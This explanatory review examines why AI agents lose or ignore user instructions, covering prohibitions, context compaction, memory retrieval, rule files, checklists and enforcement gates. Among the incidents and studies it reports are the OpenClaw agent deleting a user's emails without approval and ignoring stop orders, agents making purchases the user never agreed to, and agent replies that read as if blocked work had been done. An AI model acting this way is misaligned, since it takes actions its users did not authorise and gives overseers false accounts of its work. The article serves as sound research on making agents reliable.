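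That average includes cases where the prohibition backfired. Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's most probable answer used the forbidden word. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. Such increases were typical of failures in the bottom group, where the probability rose by 41 points on average. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not by enough to prevent the failure. Most failures therefore came from weak suppression rather than backfiring.

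The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so that imbalance did not explain the difference between them. The two groups diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There, the *feed-forward networks*, which process each token's information separately, pushed harder towards the word in failures, and attention pushed against it less. These figures come from a second version of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran every experiment.

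Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for *ironic rebound*, the effect in which people told not to think of something think of it more. They gave nine open models a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then measured the word's probability. They express the rebound in bits:

rebound = log₂ *p*(word) − average log₂ *p*(word) after the longest filler

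One bit means the probability has doubled. The word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after the longest filler. The rebound was strongest with filler related to the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models tested, showed little rebound or even the reverse.

The main measure compares a recent prohibition with a distant one, rather than with no prohibition. Any recent mention of a word tends to make it more probable, so part of the rebound may come from the mention rather than from "do not". Mann and colleagues also did not have the models write replies. If a word's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the increase is more than three bits, but a user would still almost never see the word.

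These results are compatible with Mittal's test, where prohibitions held up well. Rana demanded a single word and forbade the only good one, so the model had no acceptable answer. A model writing an essay can rephrase a sentence to avoid a forbidden word, and Mittal's forbidden words were probably seldom the obvious choice. Mittal's models are also larger or newer than Rana's, which may explain part of the difference in results.

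This suggests that a prohibition works when the model is given an alternative. "Don't use the old date library" is weaker than "use the standard date library, not the old one", because the second names what to use instead. Rana recommends leaving out the forbidden word altogether, but he did not test instructions worded that way, and an agent often needs to know exactly which file or command is off limits.

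An instruction worded as a prohibition can still require an action. An agent can obey "Don't edit the user's logs" by doing nothing to the logs, but "Don't leave temporary files behind" requires an action at the end of the task, so it has the same weakness as the closing phrase.

### When a summary drops the instruction

When a session approaches the model's maximum context length, agent software usually asks a model to summarise the work and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The agent cannot follow an instruction that the summary leaves out, even if the model attends well to everything still in its context.

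In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. By her account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she also told it "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that the workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without approval. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it didn't, so she ran to the computer to end it.

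Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent carried on after new messages such as "Stop don't do anything".

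Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to get approval. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

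Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions happened even though the rule was in the latest message. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the reminder conflicted with a false account of what the user wanted.

In a wider test, Wang and colleagues placed instructions in long contexts and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the summarising models were small. In two of the three settings, the researchers built each context by joining separate conversations on similar topics, which may make an early instruction easier to overlook than in a single real session. Calling the instruction important helped somewhat. Extracting instructions separately from the summarising step helped far more. A small model read only the user's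 messages, copied out any standing instructions, and added the list to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them.

Stronger models keep more instructions when they summarise, but they still lose some. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. When summarising, the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary still lacked about one of the three rules, and the tenth lacked about two. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one can't include it unless someone repeats it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Because some models summarise more often than others, the averages for late summaries may overrepresent the models that drop more rules.

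They also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions, taken from the SWE-chat collection. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were very uneven:

| Type of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, and the agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. The agent may also be able to recover a lost feature request from the code, but an instruction like "don't touch the logs" is often written nowhere else. An agent can therefore follow a prohibition reliably while it is in the context, but easily lose it when the software condenses that context.

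Most corrections are about how to work or what to leave alone, so they are especially at risk during compaction. Compaction is probably not the usual cause of repeated mistakes, since Tang and colleagues traced few breakdowns to lost context. But users can't see when an instruction is lost, and they may have watched the agent follow it for hours. After a compaction, they can ask the agent to list its standing instructions, then restore any that are missing. They can also keep a more permanent copy in a rule file.

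### Why small lapses are noticed

Even rare lapses add up over a long session. If a model follows an instruction at 98% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 50 steps is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

| Compliance per step | Chance of no lapse in 50 steps | Average number of lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 98% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

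Real steps are not independent. Compliance can decline as the context grows, and self-conditioning can make one lapse lead to another. If lapses cluster in this way, more sessions will have none at the same average rate, and the remaining sessions will have more lapses each.

Users also notice lapses more readily than compliance. They can see a leftover file in the folder, but nothing there shows the 49 times the agent cleaned up.

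Small tests can miss rare lapses. Mittal ran 18 trials per model for each type of rule. A model that actually complies 98% of the time would have about a 70% chance of completing 18 independent trials without a lapse.

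## Carrying corrections into new sessions with memory and retrieval

Many assistants now have a memory feature that tries to save corrections and put them back into the context of later sessions.

### The same requests in new sessions

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) examines how AI systems respond to correction without memory. In December 2025, the researchers sent six systems 1,600 requests each for messages that justify digital abuse, such as tracking a partner who has objected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the message in 54 cases and ChatGPT 5.2 in 142. The researchers then replied that the message was harmful and cited a European Union directive on violence against women. Within the conversation, the systems acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism in every eligible case.

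The researchers also put the failed requests to the same two models in new sessions, with nothing carried over from the old ones.

| Model | Failed at first | Failed again the same day | Failed again after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |

The correction had no way of reaching the new sessions, so the mistakes could be expected to return. The rates still show how stable the mistakes were. If the mistakes had depended on an unlucky draw of tokens, they would often have disappeared on a second try, but they almost never did.

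The same information worked much better when it came first. Before each request, Lyu and colleagues put a short preamble citing the directive and stating that support for such abuse would count as harmful. All six systems then refused nearly every time, including four that had refused fewer than 1% of the requests without the preamble. A memory system is likewise meant to put the correction in the context before the model answers.

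### From a correction to a saved note

Suppose a user has told an agent to delete its temporary files. For that correction to reach next week's session, a typical memory system has to complete five steps:

1. **Deciding what to save.** A model reads the conversation and picks out information that may matter later, or the user asks it to remember something.
2. **Wording the note.** The model condenses the exchange into a line such as "User wants temporary files deleted after each task".
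3. **Storing it.** The software adds the note to a collection, and may merge it with an older note on the same subject or replace that note.
4. **Retrieving it.** When a new request arrives, the software searches the collection for relevant notes.
5. **Inserting it.** The software adds the notes it has found to the context, where the model reads them along with the request.

The search usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If **q** is the embedding of the request and **m** that of a note, their cosine similarity is

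cos(**q**, **m**) = **q** · **m** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**m**‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and is lower for less related texts. The software ranks all notes by similarity and inserts the best few, such as the top five, into the prompt. Some systems also insert a short set of core notes every time, without a search.

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, the correction would reach the model intact in about 59% of later sessions (0.9⁵), and the model would still have to follow it.

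### Memory in Claude and ChatGPT

According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. A user can also tell it to "remember this". Each project has its own memory, so a correction saved in one project will not carry over to other projects or ordinary chats. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, but members of a Team or Enterprise plan have to turn it on.

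ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but it does not remember every detail of them, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind. A correction is therefore more likely to last if the user asks ChatGPT to save it, because ChatGPT may never draw on an objection that was only made in a past chat.

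### What a note leaves out

A memory system can save a correction and still get it wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. In different versions of the history, the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, limits it to certain cases, or accepts it and later changes it. The histories run to 18 sessions over several months and end with a request to which the arrangement might apply.

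The versions in which the user changes or limits an arrangement most resemble corrections. The researchers checked how two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had recorded them.

| Agent and model | Changed arrangements: old version still in memory | Changed arrangements: new version in memory | Limited arrangements in memory that kept their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 27% | 69% | 73% |
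| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 47% | 38% | 59% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 0% | 78% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 1% | 79% | 4% |

Hermes often kept outdated arrangements, while OpenJarvis almost never did but lost nearly all the limits. OpenJarvis extracts facts from one exchange at a time and has no field for where a fact applies, which probably explains the difference. Such a system could easily turn "delete your temporary files, but keep the logs in this project" into "User wants temporary files deleted".

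Both agents also recorded suggestions as if the user had agreed to them. When they saved a proposal the user had ignored, the note presented it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. In tests of LangMem, another memory system, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. LangMem saved a preference for author-read audiobooks, and all four tested models later bought one without asking. An agent that suggests a rule after being corrected could likewise save it as the user's.

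More detailed notes do not necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to the notes of a system called Mem0, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out proposals the user had ignored 53% of the time, up from 26%. When they also added whether the user had accepted each proposal, the rate fell to 29%.

These losses affect what agents do. Averaged over four small commercial models, agents acted correctly on a changed arrangement in 40% to 59% of cases, depending on which of four memory systems they used. With the complete history in the context, they did so in 74%. The memory systems therefore led to many errors, but agents still acted wrongly in about a quarter of cases when they had the complete history.

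The researchers traced wrong actions to the point where the information about the user's agreement disappeared:

| Memory system | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | In the context but not used | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Complete history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |

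With the complete history, most errors came from information that the model had and did not use.

Chen and colleagues added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words support it. The ledger and a check before consequential actions together raised the share of appropriate actions from 55–70% to 81–85%. Adding the ledger clearly improved on the checks alone for DeepSeek-Flash, but not for Qwen3.8-Flash.

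### A corrected belief that became wrong again

Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step, so each rewrite has to preserve the correction. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, tracked two false claims across rewrites of such a summary. The agent was in a simulated kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed it in the bathroom and described an unknown substance in the pot.

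The next observation contradicted both claims. In its new summary, the model corrected the room but still said the substance was in the pot. It kept that claim despite repeated observations of an empty pot, then made it vague, and finally dropped it without explicitly correcting it. Meanwhile, the model got the location wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen.

The researchers picked out this single run of a small model afterwards, so it shows that a correction can be lost this way but not how often that happens. The corrections also came from the simulated world, not from a user. Still, any memory that a model periodically rewrites carries the same risk, because each rewrite is a new prediction and can bring back an old error. Keeping each correction as a separate dated entry, and marking the entry it replaces as invalid, avoids this repeated rewriting.

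### When the request does not resemble the note

Retrieval can fail even when the stored note is good. In tests by Chen and colleagues, A-Mem's stored notes showed whether the user had accepted a proposal in 94% of the matched cases, but the notes its search returned never did. Short replies such as "make that the default" don't name their subject, so they don't resemble a later request about it. Many corrections are just as short, and one like "No, not like that" is nearly impossible to find by similarity unless the system also stores what "that" was.

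A complete note can also be hard to find. In Natangelo's example, the user's favism is in memory, and the user then reports pain when urinating. The two texts share no words and are connected only by facts that neither mentions. The usual treatment is an antibiotic, and some antibiotics are dangerous for people with favism.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tasks built around such hidden connections. In one, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes "I've arrived". The model should bring up the cello without being asked. In 289 tasks, the user has already dealt with the problem, and the model should not mention it. In three of the five categories, more than 94% of the early statements shared no content words with the later message.

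The table shows how often GPT-4.1 responded correctly, depending on how it received the earlier conversation.

| Source of earlier information | Problem still open | Problem already dealt with | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 55.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Similarity search over earlier turns | 48.4% | 62.6% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| A-Mem | 37.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
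| Core notes always in the context, plus search | 64.6% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

Similarity search did worse than giving the model everything. Including all of these conversations was easy because they averaged only 2,500 tokens, but months of chats would be harder to include. Search still did worse when the researchers lengthened the conversations to 40,000 tokens (38.3% against 45.2%).

Core notes that were always visible made the model bring up open problems more often. They also raised its rate of unnecessary reminders from 23% to 45% of the tasks where the user had already dealt with the problem. The overall score rose slightly because most tasks contained an open problem.

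GPT-5.2, a stronger model, showed the same trade-off more sharply. Given the whole conversation and high reasoning effort, it raised 94.9% of the open problems but gave needless reminders in 56% of the resolved cases. If this carries over to corrections, a model may keep applying an old rule after the user withdraws it.

### Searching for what a request will need

A model can find notes like the one about favism by searching with more than the request. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) proposes a method in which the model predicts the likely next steps, searches the memory with each of them, and then refines the steps using what it finds. For pain when urinating, a predicted step might be "choose a safe antibiotic", which is much closer to a note about dangerous drugs than the request is. However, the model has to do this extra work for every request.

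Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, moves the work to an earlier point. The system keeps a list of commitments, each with a date or a condition, and links them to the relevant notes. When the date arrives or the condition is met, the linked notes move up the ranking:

score = cos(**q**, **m**) × (1 + *W* × *b*)

Here *b* is 1 for a note linked to a commitment that has come due and 0 for all others, and *W* is normally 0.3. A linked note with a similarity of 0.40 would score 0.52 and rank above an unlinked note at 0.50. Because the boost multiplies the similarity, a linked note that is barely related to the request stays near the bottom.

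Groff tested this on 48 invented dialogues. The right note reached the top five in 21 of the 22 hard cases (95.5%), up from none. The method never promoted a note about a commitment that the user had already settled.

The starting figure is zero by definition, because a hard case is one where similarity search ranks the right note in the bottom half. The list of commitments also came from the answer key, as if the system had recorded every commitment perfectly. When another author reworded 16 of the conditions, the software recognised only 13 of them.

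Hard cases made up 17% of the dialogues in one batch and 29% in another, so most requests bear some resemblance to the note they need. But ordinary similarity search put the right note in the top five in only 55% of the easier tasks, and in 43% of all tasks with an open commitment. A better embedding model than the small one tested might do well enough on many of these tasks.

### Correcting the note instead of the conversation

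Memory can also preserve a user's mistake. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user made a doubtful claim in one chat and asked related questions in a second. In the second chat, the agent could see only its own notes from the first. In one case, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent saved this as a preference and later advised the user's clients to catalogue every item they owned.

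Across 16 models and two agent systems, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The 35.6% arises because a model can reach a similar answer by itself. Among runs of the same task, the gap was 28.4 percentage points. The saved notes are the likely cause, since the second chat had no other access to the first. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact.

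Newer models failed less often. With the Hermes agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But among the newest models, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Mao and colleagues then used MiniMax-M3 to compare ways of undoing the claim. Each correction took two messages, sent between the first chat and the second. The table shows the failure rate for later questions on the same subject as the claim.

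| Correction | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent is to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking for a change to the note worked about twice as well as retracting the claim. The differences are small partly because this model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, leaving no note to change in the rest. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes even after two requests to edit them. The agents may have added a qualification instead of removing the claim, which would explain why their answers improved anyway.

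Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it would presumably weaken good corrections as well as bad claims, an effect the experiment did not measure. A user with one wrong note is safer opening the memory settings and checking that the note has changed.

OpenAI warns that deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove something from ChatGPT's memory, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, which can include the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps.

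### Repairs that hold on a third encounter

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that has fixed a mistake once will avoid it again. In its method, *Self-Direction*, the agent reviews its attempt after a failure, writes up to 24 short examples of what to do, and trains an *adapter* on them instead of storing the lesson as text. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software can load or remove without changing the original model. When a similar task comes up, the software finds the right adapter by comparing task descriptions, much as other systems search for notes.

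The researchers took 185 tasks that an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B had failed and gave the agent each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. They compared the results with those of the same agent retrying without an adapter.

| Tasks solved | Retrying only | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
| At the first and second | 22 | 40 |
| At all three | 18 | 35 |
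| First repairs that held through the third | 42.9% | 67.3% |

Repairs lasted longer with Self-Direction, which suggests that fewer of them were lucky retries. But the agent still consistently solved only 35 of the 185 tasks. Most of the gain came from GAIA, a set of research questions, where the number of tasks solved all three times rose from 7 to 20. On command-line tasks, it rose only from 6 to 7.

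The test also made retrieval easy, because each task came back in the same form. A user's next request usually differs from the last one, and loading the wrong adapter made the agent perform worse than loading none. In normal use, the original model makes the first attempt at every task, and the software loads an adapter only after that attempt fails. The agent can therefore repeat the mistake, and it applies the lesson only if something detects the failure.

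### Saving the rule about temporary files

Memory lets a correction influence later sessions, and a clearly worded note makes this more likely. "User was annoyed about leftover files" gives the agent little to act on. A better note includes the situation, the action and the limit: "At the end of a coding task, delete the test scripts and logs you created for it, but keep everything in the `logs` folder." After asking the assistant to save this, the user should read the stored version, because the exception for the `logs` folder is the part most likely to be missing.

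Even this note has little in common with a request such as "fix the date bug", so a similarity search could easily miss it. A rule that applies to every task should not depend on a search, so it is better kept in text that the software inserts at the start of each session. The agent may still not obey it there (the access-compliance gap).

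## Rule files, checklists and automatic checks

Developers have three ways to make an agent more likely to obey a standing rule. They can write the rule in a file for the agent to read. They can turn it into a checklist and make the agent answer each item, for example by listing every file it created and whether it has deleted each one. Or they can have a program or a second model inspect the work and block it or send it back if it breaks the rule.

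### How often agents follow rule files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared real rule files with the code agents then wrote. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. From the files they kept 6,552 instructions that were specific and should leave a visible trace. A model wrote a small test program for each instruction. Its tests were acceptable for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one commit.

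Agents followed 54.4% of these 2,053 instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. The other 8.3% were followed in some commits, and average compliance was 59.8%. The median instruction applied to three commits, so some all-or-nothing results are inevitable. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86.2% in either all of them or none. If agents had followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, that share would have been at most 9%.

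Faulty tests may explain part of the split. Voria and colleagues checked 94 of the test programs by hand, and only 67 tested what the instruction required. A common fault was to treat an example as the rule itself, such as by requiring one specific file name. A test like that fails nearly every commit, even if the agent followed the instruction. Other tests were too easy to pass, so the 59.8% could be too high or too low.

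Agents followed instructions about the details of code more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). Copilot followed its files more often than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%), though the two agents' files contained different instructions. The study also had to leave out many ordinary corrections. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction to use a program that looks for style errors, but the finished code does not show whether the agent obeyed it.

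If agents always follow some rules and never follow others, a user who sees a rule broken in two sessions should not expect the agent to follow it in a third. That rule needs new wording or a check, but the other rules may be fine as they are.

### What the layout of the file changes

Common advice is to keep a rule file short and to put important rules near its top or bottom. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The target rule required the agent to start the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without a rule file, the agents wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it when the file contained the rule.

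| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, the data favour there being no effect. Position and the number of files could still have an effect of up to about six points. The contradiction result is surprising because the second file banned comments of this kind inside functions. The target rule came with a reason (an internal audit), which may have given it more weight.

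Compliance depended far more on the task than on the layout. It was above 80% on two small tasks that each needed about one function, 71.3% on building a dashboard and 45.1% on reorganising an existing sidebar. The sidebar code already contained functions without the comment, and the agent may have copied their style, but this is a guess because there was only one such task.

Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later. The pattern varied widely by task. On the dashboard task, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. On a task that added a login system, compliance did not decline steadily. McMillan noticed the trend while analysing the data and had not planned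 to test for it, so it needs separate confirmation. The trend would fit both instruction drift and self-conditioning, since every function without the comment is another example for the model to continue.

Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 complied 82.0% of the time in the sessions where it wrote code, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code with extended thinking on, and those differences may explain part of the improvement.

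The experiment tested one easy rule surrounded by harmless text. It shows that a long file does not necessarily make an agent miss a rule, but it did not test whether an agent can obey forty rules as reliably as one.

### When the file is out of date

Agents can also follow a rule file too closely. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose rule files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. A file might specify `print` for reporting messages, while every module used the `logging` library. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

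The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of their 720 choices between the two conventions (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Compliance here was much higher than Voria's team found in real commits. The projects were small, the models were recent, and every feature request forced the agent to choose between the conventions, so the rule was hard to overlook.

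The remedy was one sentence in the user's personal rule file, which applies to all projects. The rule required the agent, when documentation and code disagreed, to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting old code, and all tests passed.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The software presents the rule file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text on a web page cannot take control of an agent. The added sentence is also an instruction, so it can compete with the file. The result fits this account, but it would also fit a model that follows its most specific instruction.

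The sentence could undo some corrections. Suppose a user writes "use the standard date library" in the file because the existing code relies on an old one. The file is right and the code needs to change, but an agent that gives priority to existing code may return to the old library. The experiment did not cover this case, because all 40 projects had an outdated file and sound code. A user who adopts the sentence should exempt rules that are meant to change the code.

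### Why rule files keep growing

Outdated rules survive because people seldom delete them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled in length after its first version. Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared, and the files then started growing again.

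The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If rules were removed when they became outdated, one would expect the opposite. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a maintainer deletes a rule only when it is no longer needed and someone still knows why it was there. The chance of deletion after *a* commits is then

*h*(*a*) ≈ e^(−*ba*) × *s*(*a*)

where e^(−*ba*) is the chance that the reason is still known and *s*(*a*) is the chance that the rule is unneeded. The data gave *b* = 0.222, which means the chance of knowing the reason halves about every three commits and is down to 11% after ten. Because it shrinks so quickly, the model predicts that about three quarters of all instructions are never deleted individually. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if the author remembers the reason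 best.

Without the reason for a rule, a maintainer would have to test whether it still matters. Removing one rule at a time is not enough, because two rules may cover the same problem, and removing either one alone would then appear to change nothing. The median file had 39 instructions, which gives 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) possible combinations of instructions to keep.

Chakrabarti's remedy is to store the reason for each instruction as a comment beside it. In a controlled test, a model maintained a list of instructions over 51 rounds, working out hidden requirements from reports of failed tasks. The list ended 1.4% longer than a reference list when comments recorded which failure had led to each instruction, and 211.3% longer without those comments. Both versions met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments did not improve the results.

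A small test on real rule files did find an improvement. After a model pruned the files using comments reconstructed from their history, agents satisfied 44.2% of the instructions that applied to a set of tasks. That was only about two points more than the 42.1% they satisfied with the unpruned files. With the repositories' own rewritten files, they satisfied 37.5%.

Recording the reason for a rule takes one line. A rule about temporary files might include the note "added after `debug.log` ended up in a release". Whoever reviews the file next year can then tell whether the rule is still needed.

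### Checklists for judging and for doing

A checklist can help a judge score finished work or help an agent do the work, but one that succeeds at the first may not succeed at the second, or vice versa. Each item should cover one requirement that the judge or agent can verify. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". A good checklist has separate items for the number of points, their subject and the banned word. "Is the response engaging?" is a bad item because nobody asked for an engaging response.

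Checklists have had mixed results when models use them to judge answers. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had eight models from 2024 and early 2025 judge other models' answers. Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist, and the researchers added one only where those verdicts were inconsistent. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judge chose the better of two answers, but in none of the 48 when it scored a single answer.

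Scoring can improve a model's work indirectly. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), checklist scores served as the reward for further training, and Qwen2.5 7B's average rate of fully satisfying instructions rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. This improved the model's actual work, but it required changing the model's weights. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) reports that prompts improved with a checklist produced better answers than raw prompts. The checklist clarified the request before the model read it, and the model did not have to answer any of the items.

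Adding a checklist to an automatic check may not help much. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), one model checks whether another, acting as an airline's customer-service agent, follows company policy. The agent attempted each of 26 tasks twice. It passed both times on 9 tasks when the checking model had no checklist, and on 9 or 10 when it had one, depending on which model wrote the checklist.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

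*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares the three approaches most directly. A scripted user gave an agent a plan of, for example, ten steps, then asked for the steps out of order over 44 turns. The user also cancelled one step and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each valid step exactly once, unless the user clearly told it to redo one. One mistake anywhere counted as failure.

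The researchers tested four ways of telling the agent which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. In the first, the agent had only the conversation. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist on every turn. In the third, it received a direct instruction such as "already done". In the fourth and strictest, it received the instruction, and a program also refused to record any forbidden step. The table shows the share of ten-step projects completed without a mistake.

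| What the agent had | Qwen3.6 35B | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Direct instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent with the checklist noted that the step was marked as done, then did it again. Telling the agent what the checklist implied for the current request helped much more than showing it the list.

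Having the agent write the record itself also helped. When Qwen3 235B had to update its own list of finished and cancelled steps, it completed 70% of the ten-step projects and 79% of a set of 15-step projects. When it was only shown an accurate checklist, it completed 55% and 59%. The agent's own list worked better even though it could contain errors, which nobody corrected. This is the best evidence here for making an agent answer a checklist instead of just reading one.

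The 98% score for enforcement is little evidence of how the agents behave, because the gate itself stops nearly all the errors. A program that tried to carry out every request would have scored 99% behind the same gate. Part of enforcement's advantage over direct instructions also comes from strict scoring, which counted an agent as repeating a step if it quoted the step's code while refusing. Under a more lenient scoring rule, that advantage was no longer significant for Qwen3 235B.

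A gate works poorly when it misinterprets the task. When another model reworded the user's requests, the program that matched them to steps was still right about 97.6% of the time, but over 44 turns that meant about one misread request per project. Success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with direct instructions, while the agents that had only text did about as well as before. In a different test, where the difficulty was recognising when an action was due, Qwen3.6 35B did worse with enforcement (55%) than with no help (63%).

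Refusals can also go unnoticed. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused to record a step, Qwen3.6 35B's reply read as if the work had been done. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn removed the problem.

The gate can block a forbidden action, but it cannot make the agent perform one it has left out, such as deleting its temporary files. A developer can get round this by blocking the agent's next action, such as reporting the task as finished, until the files are gone from the folder.

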